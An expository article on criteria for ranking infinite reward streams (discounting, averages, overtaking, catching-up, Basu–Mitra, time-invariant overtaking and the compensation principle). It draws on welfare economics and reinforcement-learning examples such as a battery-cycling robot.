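# Overtaking and Compensation Criteria for Comparing Infinite Reward Streams

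## Why is it hard to compare rewards that never end?

Overtaking and compensation criteria rank infinite sequences of rewards when a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Economists proposed the overtaking criterion in the 1960s to compare plans for a society with no last generation. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) introduced the compensation principle in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* to compare sequences that the overtaking criterion leaves unranked. The same problem arises in artificial intelligence, where a designer may want an agent to run indefinitely and has to specify which of two endless futures it should prefer.

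A reward stream is an infinite sequence u = (u₁, u₂, u₃, …) of numbers, one per time step. The numbers may represent an agent's payoffs, money, or the well-being of successive generations. The rewards are bounded, meaning that no reward in the stream exceeds some fixed size. We can compare two finite lists of rewards by adding up each list and choosing the one with the larger total. This method fails for the infinite streams u = (2, 2, 2, …) and v = (1, 1, 1, …). The first T rewards sum to 2T in u and T in v, and both sums grow without limit as T increases. Both totals are therefore infinite, and comparing them does not favor either stream, even though u is plainly better because its reward is larger at every step.

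In AI, reward streams usually come from a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent picks an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a next state with known probabilities. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state. Suppose a robot earns 2 by working, which drains its full battery, and 0 by recharging. The policy "work when full, recharge when empty" yields the stream (2, 0, 2, 0, …). When transitions are random, uₜ is the expected reward at step t. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, notes that with finitely many states and actions, the stream from a stationary policy is always a repeating pattern plus a remainder with a finite sum. Researchers describe such a policy by its gain, which is its long-run average reward, and its bias, which is the reward it accumulates above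 or below that average.

### Discounting, and Ramsey's objection to it

The usual remedy for infinite totals is discounting. The designer picks a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 and values a stream at u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …, which is finite whenever the rewards are bounded. At δ = 0.99, the stream (2, 2, 2, …) has value 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 and (1, 1, 1, …) has value 100, so discounting correctly ranks the first stream higher.

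Discounting has a drawback when streams deliver their rewards at different times. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, so a reward of 2 at that distance counts for 0.73, less than a reward of 1 now. At 1,000 steps the weight is about 0.00004. Raising δ to 0.999 lifts the weight at 100 steps to 0.905, but at 1,000 steps it is only 0.368. Marcus Hutter points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical study of ideal learning agents, that every discount introduces a time scale, here 1/(1 − δ) steps, which somebody has to justify. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) accordingly treats the discount factor as part of the objective.

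The classic objection to giving later rewards less weight is moral. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if it goes on for ever. He refused to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones, a practice he called "ethically indefensible" and blamed on weak imagination. To avoid infinite totals, he assumed a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he named Bliss, and looked for the plan that minimises the total shortfall from Bliss over all time, which can be finite. On his illustrative figures, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it, and Ramsey conceded that the rule requires far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

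Before the paper, Ramsey gave an after-dinner talk that seems to conflict with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) relays a suggestion from the economist Ken-Ichi Akao that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper concerned the rate for public decisions. On that reading, a person may discount his own future welfare, but this does not permit a government to discount other people's welfare because they live later.

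Ramsey's objection to discounting applies directly to a long-running agent if its rewards stand for the welfare of people it affects at different dates. There are also engineering reasons not to discount. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should move along a line from position 0 to position 5. A step from position x costs x + 1, so the walk costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, after which costs stop. Pushing against the wall at 0 costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the walk is better because its total cost is finite. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walk costs about 11.4 and staying at 0 forever costs 10, so the "optimal" robot never leaves. A factor of 0.95 fixes this case, but the designer has to know the case to choose the factor.

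If an agent's planning horizon differs from its user's, this can also distort how much risk the agent takes. In one example from *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), an agent picks a risky action when it plans 100 steps ahead but not when it plans 200 steps ahead. A user who cares about the longer run would want the safer choice.

The designer also has reasons to keep discounting. According to *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), exponential discounting is consistent with a belief in a known, constant risk that the agent will not survive to collect its rewards. If an agent has a 1% chance of ending at each step, it reaches a reward 100 steps away with probability 0.366, the same figure as before. Ramsey's objection does not apply to this use of δ, because the later reward is less likely but no less important. However,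 this justification works only if δ matches the real risk, and practitioners often choose δ for convenience in training, which has no bearing on what the agent ought to value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that discounting gives the standard algorithms strong convergence guarantees, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a lower factor makes neural network training more stable even when the true objective has no discounting.

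Safety is another reason to limit how far ahead an agent plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists short planning horizons among the ways to limit what a system optimises for, but warns that a naive version would produce agents that cannot plan for the long term. Unlimited patience can also be a problem in itself. Hutter imagines an agent that is rewarded only for holidays and must work √l days in a row to earn l days off. If it has 110 days to live, it should work 10 days and rest 100, and if it has 10,100 days, it should work 100 and rest 10,000. The longer the agent lives, the later its holiday should start, and an agent that takes this reasoning to the limit works for ever and gets no reward.

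### Averages are too coarse

A designer who gives up discounting often uses the long-run average instead. This average, written ū, is the limit of (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n as n grows. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) observes that it suits tasks that cycle through the same situations. It also gives sensible answers in simple cases, such as 2 for (2, 2, 2, …) and 1 for the robot that works every other step.

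Some streams have no long-run average. One example is a stream of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. Its running mean swings between roughly 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

The bigger problem is coarseness, because the limiting average ignores any change to finitely many rewards, however large. For example, the mean of the first n rewards in (1000, 1, 1, 1, …) is 1 + 999/n, which tends to 1, so this stream ties with (1, 1, 1, 1, …). Hutter notes that an agent in a simple environment can follow any policy for the first k steps, then switch to the best one, and still score the same average as if it had followed the best one throughout. An agent whose only goal is its average therefore has no reason to avoid damage that lasts a million steps and then stops.

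A finer comparison subtracts one stream from the other before adding anything up. The cumulative difference between u and v after T steps is

s_T = (u₁ − v₁) + (u₂ − v₂) + … + (u_T − v_T).

For u = (5, 1, 1, 1, …) and v = (1, 2, 1, 1, …), the step-by-step differences are 4, −1, 0, 0, …, so their running sum s_T is 4 at T = 1 and 3 from T = 2 on. Both totals are infinite and both long-run averages are 1, yet u ends up ahead by 3. Ramsey used the same method in continuous time when he measured a stream's shortfall from a constant stream of Bliss.

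This method does not always rank two streams. Jonsson and Voorneveld study the pair u = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and v = (c, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), where v is u delayed by one step with the number c put in front. For c = ½, the cumulative difference between u and v is ½, −½, ½, −½ and so on. The stream with the larger total changes at every step, so neither stays ahead.

### Rankings with gaps

Because of pairs like this one, the theory uses rankings that may leave some pairs unranked. The notation u ≽ v means that u is at least as good as v. The relation ≽ is a preorder if every stream is at least as good as itself and if u ≽ w whenever u ≽ v and v ≽ w. A preorder is complete if it ranks every pair, but it need not be complete. If u ≽ v and v ≽ u both hold, the streams are equally good, written u ∼ v. If only u ≽ v holds, u is strictly better, written u ≻ v. If neither holds, the pair is unranked.

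The simplest example is the stepwise rule, under which u ≽ v if uₜ ≥ vₜ at every step t. It ranks (2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 1, 1, …) but cannot rank (1, 0, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 0, …). "Unranked" does not mean "equal". If two streams were equally good, a small bonus to one should make it better, but raising (1, 0, 0, …) to (1.1, 0, 0, …) leaves this pair unranked. Asheim (2010) points out in *Intergenerational Equity* that any explicit rule that treats all dates equally and responds to every reward must leave some streams unranked.

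### Four axioms

Economists list properties, or axioms, that a good ranking should have and ask which rankings satisfy them. Four axioms matter most.

Strong Pareto makes the ranking respond to every improvement. If uₜ ≥ vₜ for all t, and uₜ > vₜ for at least one t, then u ≻ v.

- (1, 1, 1, 1, …) ≻ (0, 1, 1, 1, …), because the left-hand stream gains 1 at the first step.
- It loses nothing anywhere else.

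Anonymity formalizes Ramsey's demand that the date of a reward have no importance in itself. If v is u with the rewards at time steps s and t swapped (uₛ = vₜ, uₜ = vₛ, and uᵢ = vᵢ for every other i), then u ∼ v.

- (5, 0, 1, 1, …) ∼ (0, 5, 1, 1, …).
- Discounting at 0.99 breaks the tie, since the 5 is worth 5 on the left and 4.95 on the right.

Under Additivity, only the differences between two streams matter. If u ≽ v, then u + a ≽ v + a for every stream a.

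- Suppose (2, 0, 0, …) ≽ (0, 1, 0, …).
- Adding (5, 5, 5, …) to both sides gives (7, 5, 5, …) ≽ (5, 6, 5, …).

Additivity is a substantial assumption because it means a gain of 1 counts the same at a step that already has 100 as at a step that has nothing. A designer who wants to give priority to the worst-off steps must therefore build that priority into the reward numbers beforehand. But Additivity also justifies comparing two streams u and v using only u − v, which is how the cumulative difference compares them.

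Tjalling Koopmans proposed Stationarity in 1960 as a condition of consistency over time. A first reward shared by both streams should not affect the choice between them: u ≽ v if and only if (c, u) ≽ (c, v), where (c, u) is the reward c followed by the stream u.

- If (2, 2, 2, …) ≽ (1, 1, 1, …), then (7, 2, 2, 2, …) ≽ (7, 1, 1, 1, …).
- The reverse holds as well, so an agent that has collected the 7 has no reason to change its mind about what comes next.

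Each of the three rules so far satisfies some of the axioms. Under the average rule in this table, u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of s_T/T is non-negative. We use the lower limit so that the rule also applies to streams without a long-run average.

| Rule | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | Additivity | Stationarity | Ranks every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise comparison | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
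| Discounted sum (0 < δ < 1) | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Long-run average | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Anonymity covers the swap of two rewards and, by repetition, any finite number of swaps, but not infinitely many at once. Infinitely many swaps would turn u = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) into v = (0, 1, 0, 1, …), and some economists have argued that these two streams should count as equal. If they do, Stationarity lets us put a 0 in front of each, so (0, 1, 0, 1, …) ∼ (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). Then u ∼ (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) by transitivity. But u has a 1 at the first step where that stream has a 0, and the two agree everywhere else, so u is strictly better by Strong Pareto. Treating the two alternating streams as equal therefore requires giving up Strong Pareto or Stationarity, which is why Anonymity is limited to finitely many swaps.

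Together, the axioms settle a large class of comparisons. Let u = (3, 0, 1, 1, …) and v = (1, 1, 1, 1, …). By Additivity, we can subtract (1, 0, 1, 1, …) from both without changing their ranking, which leaves (2, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …). By Anonymity, (0, 1, 0, …) is as good as (1, 0, 0, …), and by Strong Pareto, (2, 0, 0, …) is better than (1, 0, 0, …). So u ≻ v. The same reasoning works for any two streams that differ at only finitely many steps. The stream with the larger sum over those steps is better, and the streams tie if the sums are equal. Criteria that satisfy these axioms can therefore disagree only about streams that differ at infinitely many steps.

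## What does the overtaking criterion say, and which axioms lead to it?

Strong Pareto, Anonymity and Additivity are enough to rank any two streams that differ at finitely many steps. But many of an agent's choices change its rewards at infinitely many steps. A robot that switches to a different work cycle earns different rewards from then on, so there is no last step at which to compare totals. Economists have proposed several criteria for such pairs. The main ones all use the cumulative difference s_T but set different conditions on how it behaves as T grows.

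- Overtaking, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965: u ≽ v if there is a step T₀ such that s_T ≥ 0 for every T ≥ T₀.
- Catching-up, from David Gale's work of 1967: u ≽ v if lim inf s_T ≥ 0 as T → ∞.
- The Basu–Mitra criterion, which Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra published in 2007: u ≽ v if there is a step T₀ such that s_T₀ ≥ 0 and uₜ ≥ vₜ for every t ≥ T₀.

A lower limit (lim inf) of at least 0 means that for every ε > 0, s_T stays above −ε from some step on. Catching-up therefore allows a shortfall that shrinks to zero, whereas overtaking allows none after T₀. The Basu–Mitra criterion is the strictest, because the better stream may not have the smaller reward at any step after T₀.

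If u ≽ v under Basu–Mitra, then u ≽ v under overtaking, and if u ≽ v under overtaking, then u ≽ v under catching-up. But a strict preference under overtaking can become a tie under catching-up, because overtaking makes two streams equally good only if s_T is exactly 0 from some step on, whereas for catching-up it is enough that s_T tends to 0.

The names often cause confusion. In research on Markov decision processes, "overtaking" usually refers to Gale's condition, the one with the lower limit, so a theorem about "overtaking optimal" policies is usually about what economists call catching-up.

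### Three worked pairs

Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step, so v = (1, 1, 1, …). An upgrade costs 5 at the first step and raises every later reward by 0.1, which gives u = (−4, 1.1, 1.1, …). The cumulative difference is

s_T = −5 + 0.1(T − 1).

The cumulative difference between u and v starts at −5, reaches 0 at T = 51 after 50 steps of gains, and is positive at every later T. All three criteria therefore rank u strictly above v. A discounted sum ranks u higher only if δ is above 50/51, or about 0.980. At δ = 0.98, the discounted sum for u is 0.1 lower than for v. Overtaking has no such threshold, because T₀ can be any finite number. If the upgrade's initial loss were 5,000 instead of 5, u would still overtake v after 50,000 steps of gains.

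The other two pairs are about delay. Let (c, u) be the stream u delayed by one step, with the reward c in the gap. When we subtract it from u, almost everything cancels:

s_T = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − u₁) + … + (u_T − u_{T−1}) = u_T − c.

To compare a stream with its delayed version, we therefore only need to compare its latest reward with c.

Let u = (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …), and delay it by one step, with reward c = 0 in the gap. Then s_T = u_T, which is always positive, so overtaking ranks u strictly above (0, u) even though both streams sum to 1. Catching-up makes them equally good because s_T tends to 0. Basu–Mitra does not rank them, because (0, u) has the larger reward at every step from the second on but its running total always stays below that of u.

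Catching-up gives the more sensible answer here, because the delay loses no reward and overtaking's preference for u disappears as soon as (0, u) receives any compensation. If the delayed stream starts with 0.001 instead of 0, s_T is negative from T = 10 on, and overtaking ranks the delayed stream higher. Overtaking lacks the property that Jonsson and Voorneveld call Total Utility: if the differences uₜ − vₜ have a finite sum, then u ≽ v exactly when that sum is at least 0.

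Catching-up can also give a lot of weight to a small advantage. In another example from Jonsson and Voorneveld, u has a reward of 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 at all other steps. The cumulative difference between u and (0, u) is again u_T, so u leads by 1 at those steps and the totals are equal at all others. The lead occurs at only 9 of the first 1,000 steps and becomes rarer, but it keeps recurring, so catching-up ranks u strictly higher.

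The last pair is u = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (c, u). Here s_T is 1 − c at odd steps and −c at even steps. If c ≤ 0, s_T is never negative, and both overtaking and catching-up rank u higher. If c ≥ 1, they rank (c, u) higher. If c is strictly between 0 and 1, neither criterion ranks the pair. At c = 0.01, for example, u is ahead by 0.99 at every odd step, but its deficit of 0.01 at every even step prevents a ranking. The compensation principle does rank the pair for these values of c, and it treats the two streams as equally good at c = ½. Basu–Mitra does not rank the pair for any c, because each stream has the larger reward infinitely often.

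### Brock's axioms

*An Axiomatic Basis for the Ramsey-Weizsacker Overtaking Criterion* (Brock, 1970) derives the criterion from conditions on finite plans. A finite plan of length T is a stream with only zeros after step T. Brock's first three axioms apply to plans of the same length.

- The ranking is complete, so it ranks every pair of these plans.
- It is continuous, so a small enough change in the rewards does not reverse a strict preference.
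- It is independent across steps. If two plans have the same reward at some step, the size of that shared reward does not affect their ranking. The axiom also requires that at least three steps matter to the ranking.

Under the fourth axiom, a stream u is better than a stream v exactly when the truncation u[n] is better than v[n] for every large enough n. Here u[n] = (u₁, …, uₙ, 0, 0, …) keeps the first n rewards of u and replaces the rest with zeros. Jonsson and Voorneveld quote Brock as wanting choices between infinite programs to be "consistent with decisions on finite programs of length n if n is large enough".

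The derivation has three steps.

1. The first three axioms are the premises of a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu. For each length T, the theorem supplies functions f₁, …, f_T such that the better plan is the one with the larger sum f₁(u₁) + … + f_T(u_T).
2. A plan of length T is also a plan of length T + 1 that ends in a zero, so the functions for length T + 1 must give the same ranking of the shorter plans. Debreu's functions are unique up to a common scale and added constants, which means we can choose a single sequence f₁, f₂, f₃, … that works for every length.
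3. By the fourth axiom, u is better than v exactly when f₁(u₁) + … + fₙ(uₙ) is larger than f₁(v₁) + … + fₙ(vₙ) for every large enough n.

This has the form of overtaking, but it need not treat all dates equally. For example, the functions fₜ(x) = 0.9ᵗx satisfy all four axioms but discount later rewards. To get plain sums, we need the axioms from the previous section. Anonymity makes the functions the same at every step, apart from constants. Additivity and Strong Pareto then make the common function a rising straight line, so adding up its values amounts to adding up the rewards.

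These axioms also allow a shorter derivation that does not need Debreu's theorem. The truncations u[n] and v[n] differ at finitely many steps, so Strong Pareto, Anonymity and Additivity are enough to rank them by their sums, and u[n] ≽ v[n] exactly when sₙ ≥ 0. If we apply the fourth axiom to "at least as good" instead of "better", then u ≽ v exactly when sₙ ≥ 0 for every large enough n, which is von Weizsäcker's definition.

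The wording of the definition affects how a few pairs are ranked. For (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …), the cumulative difference is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Von Weizsäcker's definition ranks the first stream strictly higher. A version that requires a strictly larger total at every step from some point on does not, because the totals are equal at every even step.

The fourth axiom makes two claims, and they are not equally convincing. Jonsson and Voorneveld keep only one of them, in a relaxed form they call Continuity: if u[n] ≻ v[n] for every n from some point on, then u ≽ v. Together with Strong Pareto, Anonymity and Additivity, Continuity implies that u ≽ v whenever s_T is positive from some step on. These axioms still allow such a pair to be tied, as the halving stream is under catching-up. Continuity does not settle pairs whose totals repeatedly become equal, such as the two alternating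 streams above, although von Weizsäcker's definition ranks them.

The converse claim is that u ≽ v holds only if u[n] ≽ v[n] for every large enough n. This creates gaps in the ranking, because two streams cannot be compared if each has the strictly better truncation for infinitely many n. Catching-up violates the converse because it ranks (0, 1/2, 1/4, …) as equally good as (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …), even though every truncation of the first stream has the smaller sum.

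There is a good reason to reject the converse, which is that truncation leaves out the rewards a stream is about to deliver. Suppose we cut the stream of the robot that works when its battery is full and then recharges. If the cut comes just after it has worked, the total includes its reward but doesn't reflect its empty battery. A copy of the robot running one step behind has a full battery at that moment and is about to receive its reward. Which stream has the larger total therefore depends on where the cut falls in the cycle, and that tells us little about which infinite stream is better.

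### Properties of the three criteria

Jonsson and Voorneveld check each criterion against a list of properties. All three criteria satisfy Additivity, because they depend only on u − v. The last column refers to the compensation principle, under which a stream stays equally good if we delay it by one step and put its long-run average in the empty first position.

| Criterion | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | Stationarity | Continuity | Total Utility | Compensation principle |
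|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu–Mitra | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Overtaking | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Catching-up | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Most of the positive entries are easy to verify. Stationarity holds because a shared first reward adds 0 to the cumulative difference and delays the rest by one step, which does not change its long-run behavior. Anonymity holds because, if v is u with two rewards swapped, s_T returns to 0 at the later of the two steps and stays there.

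The Basu–Mitra criterion fails Continuity on the halving stream (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …). It ranks every truncation of this stream above the matching truncation of the delayed version, but it does not rank the two full streams. However, every comparison it does make follows from Strong Pareto, Anonymity and Additivity. Suppose s_T₀ ≥ 0 and uₜ ≥ vₜ from T₀ on. Replacing the first T₀ rewards of v with those of u gives a stream at least as good as v, because the two differ at finitely many steps and the new stream's sum over those steps is at least as large. By Strong Pareto, raising the remaining rewards to the level of u cannot make the stream worse. So u ≽ v under any ranking that satisfies the three axioms.

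Overtaking also cannot be represented by a score, meaning a single number for each stream that is higher whenever the stream is better. For every real number x, the stream (x + 1, x, x, …) is better than (x, x, x, …), so there would be an interval between their scores. If y is larger than x, then (y, y, y, …) is better than both streams, since it gains y − x at every step after the first and eventually makes up any deficit from the first. The interval for y would therefore lie entirely above the interval for x. Each interval would contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such score exists. The same argument works for catching-up and Basu–Mitra.

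### Why periodic streams matter

Machines, schedules and stationary policies commonly produce periodic streams. If the criteria often fail on pairs of periodic streams, they fail on the kind of choice a designer is most likely to face.

Suppose the difference u − v repeats every p steps, and let D be its sum over one period. If D is positive, s_T grows by D every p steps, so u overtakes v; if D is negative, v overtakes u. Overtaking therefore ranks two such streams whenever their long-run averages differ. If D = 0, the averages are equal and s_T repeats every p steps. Overtaking then ranks the pair only if s_T does not take both positive and negative values within a cycle.

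Whether one stream overtakes another can depend on when the rewards arrive. Suppose one machine earns 1 at every step and another earns 3 every third step. Both average 1 per step.

| Batch machine's rewards | Batch total minus steady total, repeating | Result under overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, … | 2, 1, 0 | batch machine is better |
| 0, 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, … | −1, 1, 0 | unranked |
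| 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 3, … | −1, −2, 0 | steady machine is better |

The gap also affects one-off decisions. Suppose the robot, whose stream is (2, 0, 2, 0, …), can first do an odd job that gives a reward of 0.5, leaves its battery full and delays its usual cycle by one step. Its total reward without the job is 1.5 higher at odd steps and 0.5 lower at even steps, so overtaking cannot rank the two options. If the job's reward is c, the difference after T steps is s_T = u_T − c, so overtaking cannot rank them for any c strictly between the lowest and highest rewards in the cycle. For a plant that earns 100 on delivery days and 0 on other days, overtaking cannot rank a one-day delay at any payment strictly between 0 and 100, however rare the deliveries are.

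One possible repair is to compare totals only at the end of each cycle. *Generalized time-invariant overtaking* (Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee, 2010) discusses this kind of rule, called fixed-step overtaking, which compares totals at every k-th step for some fixed k. With k = 2, the robot should take the odd job, because that puts it ahead by 0.5 at every even step. Now suppose the robot receives the same extra reward at the start whichever option it chooses. This delays all the other rewards by one step, so the robot is now ahead by 1.5 at even steps if it refuses the job, and under this rule it should refuse. Adding a reward common to both options has reversed the choice, which violates Stationarity.

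### Time-invariant overtaking

Asheim and colleagues raise a different objection, that overtaking's results depend on the order of the steps. They compare x = (3/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) with y = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). The cumulative difference alternates between 3/2 and 1/2, so x is better. They then rearrange both streams in the same way: step 2 moves to first place, every other even step moves two places earlier, and every odd step moves two places later. The streams become (0, 0, 3/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). The cumulative difference is now −1, −2, −1/2, −3/2, −1/2, −3/2 and so on, so y is better, even though each reward in x is still paired with the same reward in y.

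Their alternative, time-invariant overtaking, removes this dependence. It ranks x ≽ y if there is a finite set M of steps such that x's total is at least y's over every finite set of steps that contains M. Ordinary overtaking compares totals only over the sets {1, 2, …, T}. Asheim and colleagues prove that the new criterion satisfies Strong Pareto, Anonymity and Stationarity, and that applying the same rearrangement to both streams never changes the ranking.

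It also ranks more pairs than Basu–Mitra. For example, it ranks (1, 1/2, 1/4, …) above (−1, 1, 1/2, 1/4, …). The first stream is ahead by 2 at step 1, then behind by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on at later steps. Those later differences never add up to more than 1, so the first stream has the larger total over any set of steps that includes step 1. Basu–Mitra cannot rank this pair because the second stream has the larger reward at every step after the first.

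Like ordinary overtaking, the new criterion ranks the halving stream strictly above its delayed version. Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne proposed a principle that ranks such pairs as equally good, because the gains and losses sum to 0. Asheim and colleagues point out that more ties may leave a decision-maker with more options that no other option beats.

For periodic streams, however, time-invariant overtaking does worse than ordinary overtaking, the criterion it is meant to improve. It cannot rank two streams if one's gains and losses relative to the other both add up to infinity. Consider (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Ordinary overtaking ranks the first higher, since its cumulative lead runs 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3 and so on. Under time-invariant overtaking, we can add even steps to any finite set until the second stream has the larger total, or odd steps until the first does. The pair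 is therefore unranked, even though the first stream averages 1 per step and the second ½.

This drawback may be acceptable if the entries in a stream have no natural order. Asheim and colleagues give the example of a stream that lists individual people, where nothing determines who within a generation comes first. A single agent's rewards arrive in a definite order, so the case for ignoring that order is weaker.

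Asheim and colleagues also show that if time-invariant overtaking leaves two streams x and y unranked, one rearrangement of the steps keeps x at least level with y at every finite horizon, and another puts y ahead at every finite horizon. A criterion that ranks such a pair strictly must therefore either depend on the order of the steps or use something other than an overtaking comparison of finite totals.

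## What is the compensation principle, and why is the average the right price for delay?

Overtaking and catching-up leave the robot's odd job undecided, along with many other one-step delays of a repeating stream. Jonsson and Voorneveld close this gap with one further axiom, the compensation principle. If a stream u has a long-run average ū, then

(ū, u) ∼ u.

A payment of ū in the gap exactly offsets a one-step delay. By Strong Pareto, a smaller payment leaves the agent worse off than no delay, and a larger payment leaves it better off. The robot's stream (2, 0, 2, 0, …) averages 1, so the robot should refuse an odd job that pays 0.5 and accept one that pays 1.5. A plant that earns 100 every fiftieth day and 0 on other days averages 2 per day, so it should accept a one-day delay for any payment above 2.

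In two simple cases, the earlier axioms determine the compensation c that makes (c, u) and u equally good. If u gives reward r at every step, the two streams can differ only at the first step, so Strong Pareto requires c = r. If u has finitely many nonzero rewards, c = 0, because Anonymity makes (0, u) and u equally good, as Jonsson (2022) points out in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, the published version of his 2020 paper. The compensation principle gives the same values, since the long-run average of u is r in the first case and 0 in the second.

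### Deriving the price for a repeating stream

Let u = (a, b, a, b, …), and suppose that some initial reward c exactly compensates for delaying u by one period, so that (c, u) ∼ u.

1. By Stationarity, we can put another c in front of both streams, which gives (c, c, u) ∼ (c, u).
2. Since (c, u) ∼ u, transitivity gives (c, c, u) ∼ u.
3. Written out, (c, c, a, b, a, b, …) ∼ (a, b, a, b, a, b, …). These streams agree from the third step on, so Strong Pareto, Anonymity and Additivity rank them by the sums of their first two rewards. They tie only if c + c = a + b.

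The compensation for a one-step delay is therefore c = (a + b)/2, the average of u. The argument works because delaying a two-step cycle twice lines it up with itself again, leaving only finitely many differences to add up. For a cycle of p steps, p delays have the same effect, so pc must equal the sum of the rewards in one full cycle.

Other amounts of compensation that might seem natural lead to contradictions. Suppose the compensation for a delay equals the first reward it pushes back, which is 2 for the robot. Two delays would then make (2, 2, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) exactly as good as (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …), although the first stream has 2 more at the second step and the same rewards everywhere else.

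The derivation assumes that some amount of compensation makes the two streams equally good, which the earlier axioms do not guarantee. Overtaking satisfies all of them, but no amount of compensation makes (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and its delayed version equally good under overtaking. The earlier axioms determine what the amount must be if it exists, and the compensation principle adds the assumption that it does.

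### Which other streams have this price?

Jonsson and Voorneveld's Proposition 1 extends the result to every stream that eventually repeats. Under any ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto, Anonymity, Additivity and Stationarity:

- (c, u) ≽ u only if c ≥ ū.
- u ≽ (c, u) only if c ≤ ū.
- (c, u) ∼ u only if c = ū.

If the ranking also satisfies Continuity, the same three statements hold for every stream with a regular average. A stream has a regular average if its long-run average ū exists and, for every ε > 0, there is a length N such that any N or more consecutive rewards average within ε of ū, wherever they start. All streams that eventually repeat, converge or have a finite sum have regular averages.

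The proof shows why the starting point must not matter. Suppose a ranking accepted delay for a payment c below ū. By Stationarity and transitivity, it would also accept N delays for N payments of c. Now pick a number b between c and ū and compare u with the stream that starts with N payments of b and then continues as u. After T steps, with T larger than N, the cumulative difference is

s_T = (the last N rewards of u) − Nb.

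If N is large enough, every run of N rewards averages more than b, so the difference is positive at every later step. By Continuity, u is at least as good as the stream with N rewards of b, which is strictly better than the stream with N rewards of c. The delays therefore cannot have been acceptable under the ranking.

Jonsson and Voorneveld give an example of an average that is not regular:

(0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …).

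The blocks grow by one each time. After k pairs of blocks the stream has run for k(k + 1) steps, so a single block of length k has less and less effect on the running mean, which tends to ½. However, for every N, the stream contains infinitely many runs of N zeros and infinitely many runs of N ones. The proof fails because the last N rewards sum to 0 infinitely often. The compensation principle still sets the price at ½, since it applies whenever ū exists, but Proposition 1 does not justify that price here.

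The compensation for delay also depends on the order of the rewards. A commenter on *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post about Jonsson's work, points out that (1, 0, 1, 0, …) can be rearranged into (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …), which lowers the average, and so the compensation, from ½ to ⅓. As with overtaking, this is a smaller problem for a single agent's rewards, because they arrive in a definite order.

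### Should delay be free?

Some economists reject a positive price for delaying (1, 0, 1, 0, …). Jonsson and Voorneveld trace this view through work by Luc Lauwers, Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel, and Geoffrey Heal, who regard a preference for (1, 0, 1, 0, …) over (0, 1, 0, 1, …) as a kind of bias towards the present. The fixed-step rule from the previous section avoids this preference. Nakamura (2025) notes in *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* that the two streams have equal totals at every second step, so the rule treats them as equally good.

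Under the compensation principle, the first stream is better by exactly ½. The difference comes from the empty step that the delay adds at the start, not from later rewards counting for less. Delaying (1, 1, 1, …) without compensation gives (0, 1, 1, …), which is worse by 1 for anyone who accepts Strong Pareto. Delaying (1, 0, 1, 0, …) loses only ½, because that stream gives a reward only half the time. An economist who wants the delay to cause no loss has to give up Strong Pareto or Stationarity, for the reason given in the first section.

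Nakamura weakens Strong Pareto to uniform Pareto, which requires a strict preference only if one stream is better at every step by at least some fixed amount. Together with a form of continuity and several other axioms, this leads to ranking streams by their long-run averages alone, provided the averages exist. The reward at any one step then has no effect on the ranking, so (c, u) ∼ u for every c. Jonsson notes that the average rule therefore satisfies the compensation principle, but only trivially. The principle determines a specific compensation for delay only in combination with Strong Pareto.

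### Discounting leads to the same price

A fixed discount factor δ also determines the compensation for a delay. Let V be the discounted sum of u. Delaying u by one period and putting c first gives the stream (c, u), whose discounted sum is c + δV. This equals V when c = (1 − δ)V. For (1, 0, 1, 0, …), V is 1 + δ² + δ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − δ²), so c = 1/(1 + δ). For (0, 1, 0, 1, …), c = δ/(1 + δ).

| Discount factor | Price of delaying (1, 0, 1, 0, …) | Price of delaying (0, 1, 0, 1, …) |
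|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| 0.99 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 |
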